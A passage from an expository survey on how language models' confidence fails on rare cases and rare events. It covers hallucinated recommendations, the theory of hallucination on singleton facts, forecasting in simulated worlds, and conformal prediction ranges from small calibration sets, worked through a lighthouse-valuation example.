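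They tried to control for how much the models had seen about each disease by comparing diseases with the same number of cases in their collection of records, assuming this number reflects how much doctors have published about each disease. The accuracy gap hardly changed, going from 15.9 to 15.1 percentage points. But the number of published cases is a crude proxy for a model's training data, and a more direct matching of diseases left only 13 pairs. They also cite a study by Chen and colleagues, which found that accuracy did not fall with prevalence but was tied to how often the medical literature mentions a disease. So it remains unclear whether the models were less accurate because few people have these diseases or because little has been written about them.

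Missing information is a less likely explanation, because a conventional program did much better with the same findings. That program's 25.6% accuracy may be inflated, since one curator created nearly all of the patient records and also wrote many of the disease profiles. With the strictest correction for this overlap, its accuracy on ultra-rare diseases drops to 5.2%, about the level of the best small models. But it was right 23% of the time on three outside collections of patients, which suggests that the strictest correction goes too far.

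### Toys that are not in the catalog

Product recommendations show a similar pattern. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, asked four models to recommend films, toys and local businesses based on users' past choices, then checked whether each recommended item existed in the catalog. Between 97% and 99% of the films did, but only 39% to 51% of the toys. Many toys are obscure products that few websites mention.

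The models' average confidence stayed between 67% and 86%, and depended more on the model than on the catalog. All four were therefore underconfident about films and overconfident about toys. Ravikumar also held back one item from each toy buyer's history and split the buyers by that item's popularity. For buyers with less popular items, the share of recommendations that existed fell from 52.1% to 28.2% for Mistral Large and from 50.0% to 40.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but their confidence hardly changed.

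He then tried to filter out the invented items with a conformal method. It uses data from a separate set of users to set a confidence threshold that keeps a chosen share of the real items, such as 90%, and discards everything below it. Across 48 combinations of model, catalog and threshold, the share of invented items fell by at most 1.65 percentage points, and in 18 combinations it rose. The method kept most of the real items, as it is designed to, but it cannot remove invented items whose confidence is just as high.

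Ravikumar suspects that the models took the confidence question to be about how well an item suits the user, which may partly explain why their confidence seemed to ignore rarity. If so, these results don't quite prove that the models were overconfident about the items' existence. When he reworded the prompt to draw attention to the catalog, Claude's average confidence about local businesses fell from 67% to 53%, even though more of its recommendations existed than before.

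The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for facts in general: models make more errors on less popular facts, but their confidence does not fall in proportion.

### Facts that appear once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason to expect errors on rare facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a person's birthday is missing from a model's training data, the model can't infer it from the rest.

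Their argument uses an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of a large sample made up of items that appear exactly once estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear once, about 20% of future birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A base model, which has only learned to imitate its training text, will produce a date about as often as the text does, and an invented date is wrong 364 times in 365. So it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

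More precisely, let $sr$ be the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, $N$ the number of training examples and $E$ the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. With at least 99% probability, the error rate satisfies

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; sr - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

The two middle terms are small when questions have many wrong answers and the training set is very large. The last term, $\delta$, measures a kind of miscalibration. A model can avoid the errors by answering "I don't know" more often than that answer appears in its training text, but $\delta$ then grows because the model no longer matches the text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) contained an earlier version of the result that did not include questions or "I don't know" answers.

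The theorem puts a lower bound on errors, but not on overconfidence. A base model that spreads its guesses over 365 dates gives each of them a tiny probability, which accurately reflects its uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues cite GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The bound also applies only to facts without a pattern. A lighthouse's price depends partly on its size, condition and local market, so a model can infer some of it without having read about any lighthouse sale.

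More training data would lower the floor only slowly. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) studies a simplified model in which the $i$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. With $m$ training examples, the share of items seen once shrinks in proportion to $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$. The measured $\alpha$ for a collection of stories was about 1.11, so ten times as much data would reduce the share by only about a fifth. For computer code, with an $\alpha$ of 1.5, the same increase would more than halve it.

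Kalai and colleagues explain why models guess instead of admitting ignorance by looking at how developers grade them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a better expected score than declining to answer. Models differ widely in how often they decline. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions on a test of factual knowledge, and o4-mini declined 1%.

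Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold $t$ and to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $q$ then expects

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive exactly when $q > t$. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points. The argument explains guessing better than it explains high stated confidence, though. A benchmark that only marks answers right or wrong gives a model no reason to call a guess 80% certain when it could call it 20% certain.

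### When the prompt leaves something out

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They first added warnings of increasing strength, from a note that some details might be incomplete to advice to answer cautiously. The warnings barely affected accuracy or confidence. GPT-5 was slightly underconfident with and without them. Its accuracy was 82% to 84%, and its average confidence was 80% to 81%. GPT-4o was overconfident by 9 to 13 percentage points. Mistral-7B was right half the time, but its confidence was 97% or more.

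The researchers had not removed any information, and the models were about as accurate as before, so a well-calibrated model should also have kept its confidence steady. The researchers, however, take the steady confidence as a sign that models ignore uncertainty.

Another test replaced the correct option with "insufficient information". GPT-5 chose this option only 19% of the time and GPT-4o 38%. However, GPT-5's average confidence was lower, at 69% against GPT-4o's 86%. It gave a wrong answer with high confidence on 18.6% of the questions, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o. The test is a little unfair, because the description of the patient was still complete. A doctor who knew the answer but didn't see it on the list might well pick the closest option instead of declaring the information insufficient.

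Jiang and colleagues deleted the most informative 30% of each patient's findings. On ultra-rare diseases, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro without reasoning fell from 18.6% to 5.6%. The accuracy of their conventional program fell less, from 25.6% to 16.6%.

Confidence can also depend too much on the amount of information. Jiang and colleagues measured the program's confidence by the score gap between its first and second diagnoses, and flagged the cases where confidence was highest as fit to accept. They flagged none of the 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings, but about a quarter of those with more than fifteen. Yet the program was right for 19.4% of the patients with one or two findings, not much below the 24.0% for patients with eight to eleven.

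The lighthouse's eight comparables are also part of the prompt, but the evidence that such examples improve calibration is old and weak. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (2023) varied the number of worked examples in the prompt from zero to eight. With few examples, accuracy and calibration error mostly rose together, and both jumped when the first example was added. Giving a model one comparable may therefore improve its estimate but also make its confidence less accurate.

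Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, found that examples clearly reduced the calibration error of a small model, Flan-T5, on only two of seven tasks. Some of their figures look wrong. On a two-answer task, they report 95% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.9. A model's confidence in the more likely of two answers is at least 50%, so if the model is right 95% of the time, its confidence can't be off by 90 percentage points on average.

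### Hard questions about familiar subjects

Models are also overconfident about common subjects. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they got 59% right. On easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

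In people, psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. A simple explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does when questions get harder or easier. This leaves the model overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built one in which only the difficulty changes. A model is given a person's sex and current age, predicts the age at death, and estimates the chance that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual chance. For the 1-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the actual chance was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, their average confidence was 80.5%, while the actual chance was 92.0%. Human lifespans are among the best documented quantities, so rarity can't explain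 these errors, and neither can a lack of relevant facts in the prompt.

The effect was much weaker in models that reason before answering. Michael and colleagues found that for each percentage point drop in the best achievable accuracy, overconfidence grew by 0.73 points in ordinary chat models and 0.17 points in reasoning models. Since the models' accuracy was close to the best achievable, a 10-point drop in accuracy lowered a chat model's confidence by only about 3 points and a reasoning model's by about 8. On average, the reasoning models were hardly overconfident on this task. They may have been helped by public life tables, which a model can use to reason its way to an answer and which don't exist for lighthouses.

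### The same questions in rarer languages

To test whether rarity affects overconfidence separately from difficulty, one would ideally ask the same question in a common form and a rare form. Translation comes close to this. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, compared models' answers to exam questions in English with their answers to professional translations into 16 African languages, most of which have little text on the web. He tested small and medium-sized models, with up to 32 billion parameters, and measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen option.

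The models were half as accurate in the African languages as in English. Their confidence was much worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.60 against 0.82 in English, and their calibration error was 0.19 higher. On their own, these figures would suggest that scarce data makes models' confidence unreliable.

Grimbly then kept only the hardest English questions, judging difficulty by how often about 5,000 other models had got them wrong, until accuracy in English was as low as in the African languages. The gap in AUROC nearly vanished, because confidence also ranks answers poorly on hard English questions. The calibration gap reversed, with the African answers better calibrated by 0.09. That reversal is probably due more to the choice of English questions than to the African languages. Questions that most models get wrong include many that models answer confidently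 but wrongly, so selecting them makes calibration in English look especially bad.

Grimbly also compared questions whose English versions were equally hard. Between 54% and 91% of the gap in AUROC remained, depending on the measure of difficulty and the weighting. But questions matched this way aren't equally hard for the model once they are in Wolof, and accuracy was still lower in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty. The gap in AUROC was largest where the gap in accuracy was largest, and a line fitted to the two gaps is near zero where accuracy is equal. Grimbly concludes that the comparison can't separate weaker confidence from harder questions.

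For someone who has to use the answers, the cause of overconfidence may matter less than how many answers are usable. In Grimbly, a model could answer 7.6% of the African-language questions, taking its most confident answers first, without exceeding its error rate in English. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 50.8%, so low accuracy and poor ranking each account for about half of the shortfall from 100%. Recalibration reduced the calibration error from 0.43 to about 0.05 but left the 7.6% unchanged, because it doesn't alter the order of the answers.

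Rarity probably matters mostly because it makes questions harder, and confidence falls too little in response. Hard questions about human lifespans produce the same overconfidence without any rarity, and the clearest sign of a separate effect in Grimbly's data shrinks as accuracy becomes more equal. Rarity could still have a smaller separate effect, because none of these experiments compares a rare subject with a common one that is equally hard for the model. For the lighthouse, a valuation system's record on other hard-to-price buildings of any kind is therefore more useful than the number of lighthouse sales in its training data.

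## Do models overstate or understate the chance of rare events?

A bank that lends against the lighthouse may care less about its likely price than about the chance that it sells for under half the valuation. None of the eight comparables did, so the chance is probably small, but the bank would offer a very different loan if it were 10% rather than 1%. Models usually give ranges that are too narrow, which suggests that they assign too little probability to unlikely outcomes. But when researchers asked about particular rare events, the models gave probabilities that were too high.

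Real outcomes give little evidence about whether models overstate or understate the chance of rare events. A one-off case, such as the sale of a lighthouse, has only one outcome. Even among 100 unrelated events that each have a 1.5% chance, there is a 22% chance that none happens. Researchers can ask models about past events instead, but a model may have seen the answers in training.

Many events also share a cause. A property crash would halve prices in many towns at once, so 100 forecasts for 100 towns may be little more informative than one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) illustrates this with an example in which a hidden flip of a fair coin sets the chance of heads for every toss in a long series at either 2/3 or 1/3. A calibrated forecaster who hasn't seen any tosses says 50% each time, while one rival always says 67% and another always says 33%. The calibrated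 forecaster has the best expected score, but in a long series she almost never wins, because one of the rivals has guessed the hidden flip correctly. A forecaster with an excellent record on rare events may likewise have made one lucky bet on a boom or a crisis.

### A thousand replays of one moment

Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, avoided these problems by asking about simulated worlds, which, unlike the real world, can be replayed to measure the probability of a one-off event. They ran a simulation to a chosen moment, saved it, and gave the models a written report on its state and history. Then they continued from the saved moment 1,000 times, changing only the random numbers. If a nuclear meltdown happens in 15 of the 1,000 replays, its probability at that moment was about 1.5%, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points.

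They used three simulators. Micropolis is the open-source version of the city-building game SimCity, here running without a player. FreeCiv is a strategy game in which five computer-controlled civilizations compete. Starsim models the spread of a disease.

In the city simulator, the researchers paused 15 cities at two moments each and asked 25 questions about each of four periods, ranging from 3 to 10 game years. This gave 3,000 questions, such as whether an airplane would crash or a monster would appear. Rare events here are those that happened in at least one replay but in no more than 5% of replays. The city simulator had 940 questions about such events, and the strategy game had another 300.

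### Scoring forecasts near zero

When the true probability $q$ is known, a forecast $f$ can be scored against $q$ instead of against a single outcome. The excess Brier score is $(f-q)^2$, the part of the expected penalty that a better forecast could have avoided. The excess logarithmic score, in bits, is

$$q\log_2\frac{q}{f} + (1-q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{1-f}.$$

For an event with a true probability of 0.015, the two scores are:

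| Forecast | Excess Brier score | Excess logarithmic score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0002 | Infinite |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.087 |
| 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.039 |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.025 |
| 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| 0.30 | 0.081 | 0.421 |

Errors between 0.0001 and 0.05 add so little to the Brier score that, in a mixed set of questions, they are negligible beside ordinary errors on events with a probability near 50%. On the logarithmic score, if an event's true probability is 0.015, a forecast of 0.10, about 7 times too high, receives the same expected penalty as a forecast of 0.0001, which is 150 times too low.

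Lee and colleagues therefore use the logarithmic score for rare events. They first raise any forecast below 0.001 to 0.001, so a model that wrongly gives such events zero probability is penalized only slightly, by 0.039 bits for this event.

Someone who fears missed disasters may want a score that is harder on underestimates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, designed one for a related problem: estimating how often a language model produces a particular rare output, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their penalty is

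$$B(q \mid f) = \int_q^f (t-q)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

With $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ both zero, this penalty is half the squared error. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to errors near zero. When $\alpha$ is above about 1.5, an underestimate by a given factor is penalized more than an overestimate by the same factor. A positive $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite for an estimate of zero. In the experiments, a method that tended to overestimate could rank best when underestimates were penalized more, but it usually ranked lower when the penalties were roughly symmetric. Which forecaster is best at rare events therefore depends on the penalty chosen for each kind of error.

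### What 24 models forecast

Lee and colleagues compared 24 models, from Llama 4 Scout to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with two simple forecasts. One gives every rare event a probability of 0.05. The other, the base rate, is the average true probability for the same kind of question in the other simulated worlds.

| | City simulator | Strategy game |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-event questions | 940 | 300 |
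| Average true probability | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| Models' average forecasts | 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.13 to 0.34 |
| Models that beat a constant 0.05 | None | None |
| Models that beat the base rate | 16 | 9 |

Every model's average forecast for the rare events was too high. In the city simulator, the averages were too high by a factor of about 3 to 20, and more capable models overstated the chance by less.

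The researchers requested the lowest reasoning setting that each model supports, so the results may understate what the models can do. They raised the setting by one level for seven models on 200 strategy-game questions, which had true probabilities between 5% and 95% and so did not cover the rare events. Five of the models improved slightly, but all seven still did worse than forecasting 50% for every question.

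The number of questions in a prompt mattered more. Eight models answered the same questions about five cities in prompts of different sizes. Their forecasts for rare events were on average 15 percentage points too high with one question per prompt and 7 points too high with 50. Some of the single-question error came from copying the instructions, which gave 0.65 as an example of an answer. GPT-5 Mini returned exactly 0.65 to about a quarter of the single-question prompts. A bank asking about one lighthouse also sends a single question, so it should keep example numbers out of the prompt.

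### Too high, or unable to tell the questions apart?

The constant forecast of 0.05 has an unfair advantage, because whoever chose it knew that every event in the set had a probability of 5% or less. The models' prompts didn't include this information and mixed rare events with likely ones.

Suppose half of all questions have a true probability of 0.01 and half have 0.21, and a forecaster can't tell which are which. The calibrated answer to every question is 0.11. If someone then separates out the questions with a true probability below 0.05, the forecasts look eleven times too high on those questions and too low by almost half on the rest.

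The city questions show how large this effect can be. The average true probability over all 3,000 questions is about 0.18, calculated from the figures Lee and colleagues give for each group. A forecaster who answered 0.18 every time would be calibrated over the whole set but twelve times too high on the rare events. On those events, 20 of the 24 models scored better than this kind of forecast. In the strategy game, the models' forecasts for rare events averaged 0.21 and the base rate averaged 0.17, against a true average of 0.02. So a forecaster who knew only the true average for each kind of question would show most of the same apparent overstatement.

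The models' forecasts in the strategy game were also too low for likely events. On questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, the average forecast rose only from 26% for the least likely events to 38% for the most likely. On 50 questions about nearly certain events, every model did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. The models mostly failed to tell likely events from unlikely ones, and a forecaster who can't do that will overstate the chance of unlikely events and understate the chance of likely ones.

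A better test of overstatement is to collect all forecasts of about 5%, whatever the true probabilities, and check how often those events happen. Lee and colleagues report something close to this for the strategy-game questions with probabilities between 5% and 95%. Forecasts below 10% averaged 4.9%, while the true probabilities of those events averaged 43.6%. By this measure, the models drastically understated the chances. But this figure is distorted too, because the set contained no events rarer than 5% and the researchers chose questions whose probabilities were spread evenly over the range.

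The models may also have lacked information, since they saw only a summary of the saved state, while the replays started from the complete state. In the disease simulator, though, a textbook calculation using the numbers in the summary forecast new infections better than 17 of the 24 models did, so the summary had enough information for most models to do better.

Correcting a model by lowering all its small probabilities would therefore be a mistake. In the strategy game, Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score of all 24 models on rare events but the third worst on questions between 5% and 95%. The models that did well on rare events in that game were the ones that gave low forecasts to everything. But in the city simulator, models that scored well on rare events generally scored well on the other questions too, which suggests that they could recognize which events were rare. If a model forecasts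 a 10% chance that the price will collapse, the bank has reason to ask what sets this lighthouse apart from other buildings rather than divide the forecast by seven.

### Judging forecasts only after disasters

Lee and colleagues chose the rare events by their measured probability. In public life, people more often choose them by outcome, examining forecasts only after something terrible has happened. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter after a trial over the failure to warn the public of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court cleared the scientists in 2015.

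Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, showed that this practice rewards alarmism. Suppose an event has probability $q$, and a forecaster who reports $p$ receives a Brier score only if the event happens. Her expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2,$$

which is smallest at $p = 1$, however unlikely the event. She does best by always predicting disaster, since nobody scores her false alarms.

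The same thing happens with forecasts of quantities. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 1. Each outcome was the sum of a part that a perfect forecaster knows and a part that nobody can predict. An "extremist" knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast.

| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
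|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always gives the overall average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but looks like the best when forecasters are scored only on extreme outcomes. The effect is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict. If the perfect forecaster knows nearly everything about each outcome, she scores best on the extreme outcomes too.

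Sorting forecasts by outcome is misleading even if none are discarded. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, and people then ask whether anyone had predicted such high demand. Even calibrated forecasts will usually be too low on the days with the highest demand. A valuation firm that reviews only its worst misses would make the same mistake and end up preferring a system that warns of a price collapse for every building.

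Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by forecast instead of by outcome. To emphasize extremes, they use scores that put the weight on thresholds and still count every case. One of these is

$$\int w(z)\,\bigl(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz,$$

where $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $z$, $y$ is the actual outcome, and $w(z)$ is larger for the thresholds that matter most. It adds up Brier scores for the question "will the outcome be at most $z$?" over all those thresholds. With weight only on the region of the highest 5%, the perfect forecaster scores 0.018 and the extremist 0.575, where lower is better. For the bank, this would mean scoring the probability of a very low price for every building, including the many that sold normally. But the forecaster who always gives the overall distribution scores 0.019, so a fair score can still need many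 cases to separate a good forecaster from an uninformed one.

### Numbers that outgrew their ranges

Lee and colleagues also asked for ranges in the strategy game, for quantities such as the number of cities a civilization would capture. Ranges meant to contain 90% of outcomes contained 22% to 77% of them, depending on the model. Many were in the wrong place as well as too narrow. Outcomes should exceed the 75th percentile that a model forecasts at most a quarter of the time, but at the longest horizon they exceeded it 56% of the time.

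Models give rare events too much probability, yet many outcomes fall outside their ranges. A simple explanation is that most quantities in the strategy game grow strongly after the point where the report ends, and the models underestimated this growth. The average forecasts were also too low on questions about events, or about whether a quantity would reach a given level, when the probabilities were between 5% and 95%. A more complicated possibility is that naming an event makes it seem more likely, while a range requires the model to think of the unusual outcomes itself.

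To see whether the same error occurs outside games, the researchers gave 28 models measles figures for American states from 1,339 outbreak seasons that began between 1928 and 1962. When the models forecast twenty weeks ahead, the outcomes exceeded their 75th percentiles 82% of the time. Most of the prompts showed the numbers without mentioning measles, but in a smaller comparison, naming the disease did not reduce the error.

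The measles check has a weakness similar to the forecaster's dilemma. The researchers selected seasons with sufficiently large outbreaks and used the complete record to start each forecast before the peak. The models had no data showing that a large outbreak was still to come, so even calibrated forecasts would have looked too low. The error is large enough to suggest that selection doesn't explain all of it, but the 82% can't be taken as the error rate for outbreaks in general.

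### People and small probabilities

People make similar errors. In 1978 the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked Americans how many people die each year from various causes. The answers were too high for rare causes such as botulism and tornadoes, and too low for common ones such as strokes and diabetes. As with the models, this pattern may only reflect uncertainty, because people who are unsure about all the figures tend to give answers that are too close together.

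How people learn about a rare outcome also affects how much weight they give it. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found in 2004 that people who read a description of a gamble choose as if its rare outcome were more likely than it is, while people who learn about the gamble by trying it out choose as if that outcome were less likely. One reason is that the rare outcome often doesn't occur in a few tries, just as eight sales may not include a collapse in price.

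It is unclear whether people or models are better at forecasting rare events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on its benchmark of real-world questions. Such questions include too few rare events to show which group is better at forecasting them. In a 2022 tournament, Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. Lee and colleagues note that tournaments have not yet been able to assess accuracy on questions of this kind.

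## What can conformal prediction guarantee from a handful of comparables?

Since models' stated ranges are usually too narrow, the bank might prefer a range built from the valuation system's actual errors. Conformal prediction can build one from scratch, though researchers have also used it to widen models' stated ranges. Its guarantee holds for any valuation system and any number of past sales, provided that the lighthouse is exchangeable with them. But with eight comparables the bank can get an 80% range, not a 90% one, and even that has conditions that are easy to miss.

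### The method and its proof

The most common version, split conformal prediction, keeps the cases that train the model apart from the cases that set the range. It has four steps:

1. Train the valuation system on one set of sales, then leave it unchanged.
2. Take $n$ other sales as the calibration set and measure the system's error on each.
3. Choose a nominal level $1-\alpha$ and compute $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
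4. Find the $k$-th smallest error, and include in the range every price that would give an error no larger than this. If $k$ is greater than $n$, the range is infinite.

For the lighthouse, let the error be $|\ln(\text{price}/\text{estimate})|$, so that a sale at half the estimate counts as much as a sale at double. The eight comparables then have these errors, in order of size:

0.020, 0.039, 0.073, 0.113, 0.163, 0.270, 0.329, 0.470

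At a nominal 80%, $k$ is $9 \times 0.8 = 7.2$, rounded up to 8. The eighth error is 0.470, from the building that sold for 1.6 times its estimate. The range runs from $e^{-0.470}$ to $e^{0.470}$ million, or 0.625 to 1.60 million. At a nominal 90%, $k$ is 8.1, rounded up to 9. There is no ninth error, so the range is infinite.

The proof needs only the ranks of the errors. Add the lighthouse's own error, which nobody will know until it sells, to the other eight. If the nine cases are exchangeable, the lighthouse's error is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. (This ignores ties, which can only raise the coverage.) The price falls inside the range exactly when the lighthouse's error is among the $k$ smallest of the nine. Hence

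$$P(\text{price in range}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

So the range from 0.625 to 1.60 million has an 8/9 (88.9%) probability of containing the price. Rounding makes this higher than the 80% the bank asked for.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the valuations. A bad system makes large errors and gets a wide range. The choice of error measure doesn't affect the guarantee either, though it does affect the range. If the bank used the percentage error instead of the logarithm, the same rule would give 0.40 to 1.60 million. But the bank has to choose the measure before it sees the errors, or it could pick whichever gives the narrowest range.

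The infinite range at 90% is correct. The lighthouse's error has a 1-in-9 chance of being larger than all eight others, which is more than the 10% that the bank allows. The method makes no assumption about how much larger it could be, so no finite range can guarantee 90% coverage. In general, a finite range needs $n \ge (1-\alpha)/\alpha$ cases, which is 9 at a nominal 90%, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%.

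*RSA-CP* (Bhagwat, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that small calibration sets also make the range change in large steps. If the bank asks for 77%, the rule takes the seventh error and gives 0.72 to 1.39 million. From 78% to 88%, the range is 0.625 to 1.60 million, and at 89% it becomes infinite.

The bank originally worried that the lighthouse would sell for less than half its valuation. To address this, it can use a one-sided version, which ranks only how far each price fell below its estimate. The lowest of the eight ratios is 0.72, so the chance that the lighthouse sells for less than 0.72 million is 1 in 9. The chance that it sells for less than 0.5 million is then between 0 and 11%, and with only eight sales the bank can't narrow that range without further assumptions.

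### Lucky and unlucky calibration sets

The 8/9 probability is an average over everything that could have turned out differently, including which eight buildings happened to sell. If those eight were unusually easy to value, their errors are small and the range is too narrow for most other buildings. If they were unusually hard to value, the range is wider than necessary.

The size of this effect follows from a simple law if the errors are independent draws from one continuous distribution, which is a slightly stronger condition than exchangeability. Let $F(r)$ be the share of all errors that are no larger than $r$. If the bank fixes its threshold at the $k$-th smallest calibration error, $R_{(k)}$, and applies it to an endless supply of further buildings, it will cover a share $C = F(R_{(k)})$ of them. Whatever the distribution, each $F(R_i)$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and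 1. So $C$ is the $k$-th smallest of $n$ uniform random numbers, which has a well-known distribution:

$$C \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k), \qquad \text{with mean } \frac{k}{n+1}.$$

For the lighthouse, the true coverage follows a Beta(8, 1) distribution. It is below 80% only if all eight errors fell among the smallest 80% of all errors, and the chance of that is $0.8^8$, or 17%. Likewise, the chance that the true coverage is below 90% is 43%, and the chance that it is below 69% is 5%.

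A bank that wants to be fairly sure about the coverage of its own threshold therefore needs many more sales than it needs for a finite range. Even if it uses the largest error as its threshold, it needs 29 sales to be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage, because 29 is the smallest $n$ for which $0.9^n \le 0.05$.

| Coverage | Cases needed for a finite range | Cases needed to be 95% sure of that coverage |
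|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 14 |
| 90% | 9 | 29 |
| 95% | 19 | 59 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 |

The mathematics here is old. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) states an equivalent condition using the binomial distribution and shows that it follows from classical results about tolerance regions, a subject that dates to Samuel Wilks's work in 1941.

### Does this matter for a single sale?

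Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, argue that the usual guarantee can give hospitals a false sense of safety. The guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets, but a hospital calibrates a system once and then uses it on many patients, so the coverage it gets depends on that one set.

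To demonstrate the problem, they trained a model to recognize nine types of tissue in microscope images of the colon. They calibrated it for 90% coverage on many separate small sets of images and measured the coverage each one gave. With ten images per set, average coverage was above 90%, as the theory predicts, but 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%. The Beta law predicts almost the same share, $0.85^{10}$, or 19.7%. Coverage below 85% disappeared only with sets of 200 images.

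They are right about hospitals, but the objection is weaker for a one-off case. A bank that values a single lighthouse from its own eight comparables draws the calibration set and the new case together, once. The probability that the price falls inside the range is 8/9, which accounts for chance in both the comparables and the new case. If the bank valued a hundred unusual buildings this way, each from its own eight comparables, about 89 of the prices would fall inside their ranges. If it used the same eight comparables for all hundred buildings, the objection would apply in full, because one unlucky set would make all the ranges too narrow.

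### Stricter thresholds for small samples

A bank that reuses its comparables can protect itself with a higher threshold. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, calls his version the Small-Sample Beta Correction. The user names a target coverage $1-\alpha^*$ and an acceptable risk $\delta$ of falling short of it. The procedure then uses the Beta law to find the smallest threshold with

$$P(C \ge 1-\alpha^*) \ge 1-\delta.$$

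With 50 calibration cases and a coverage target of 90%, the ordinary method uses the 46th smallest error, which leaves a 43% chance that the true coverage is below 90%. With $\delta$ set to 10%, the correction uses the 49th smallest error, which reduces that chance to 3%. The 48th would leave an 11% chance, which is above $\delta$.

If even the largest error isn't enough, the procedure flags the request as infeasible. That happens for the lighthouse at both 90% and 80% coverage if the bank accepts only a 5% risk. With eight sales, the procedure can certify at most 69% coverage at that risk, or 75% if the bank accepts a 10% risk.

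The documentation for Zwart's software, SSBC, slightly overstates what small samples can guarantee. With 20 cases, no threshold can bring the risk of missing 90% coverage below $0.9^{20}$, or 12%, yet the *Theory and Deployment Guide* describes the guarantees as exact for any number of cases, including 20. Its example for 50 cases and a 5% risk gives a corrected miss rate of about 5.7%, but the Beta law allows only 2/51, or 3.9%.

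In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) arrive at essentially the same correction for engineering, where fast approximate models replace slow simulations. With 100 calibration cases and nominal coverage of 90%, they find that about 46% of ordinary conformal predictors have true coverage below 90%, and about 10% have true coverage below 86%. A large data set doesn't always solve the problem, because an engineer may want a separate range for each part of an aircraft, and some parts have few simulations.

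The corrected ranges are wider, sometimes too wide to be useful. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues suggest that the user can then accept a lower minimum coverage, or less confidence that the ranges reach it. A few dozen cases can be enough for a user who accepts wider ranges. Kladny and colleagues had concluded that guarantees for a single calibration set are informative only when the set is very large, which is true for a user who keeps the ordinary threshold.

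### A Bayesian version

Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, want a statement about the observed calibration set rather than an average over hypothetical sets. They quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who observed that an astronaut leaving for Mars wants to know whether his own vehicle will last and would find little comfort in the average life of a hypothetical population of vehicles.

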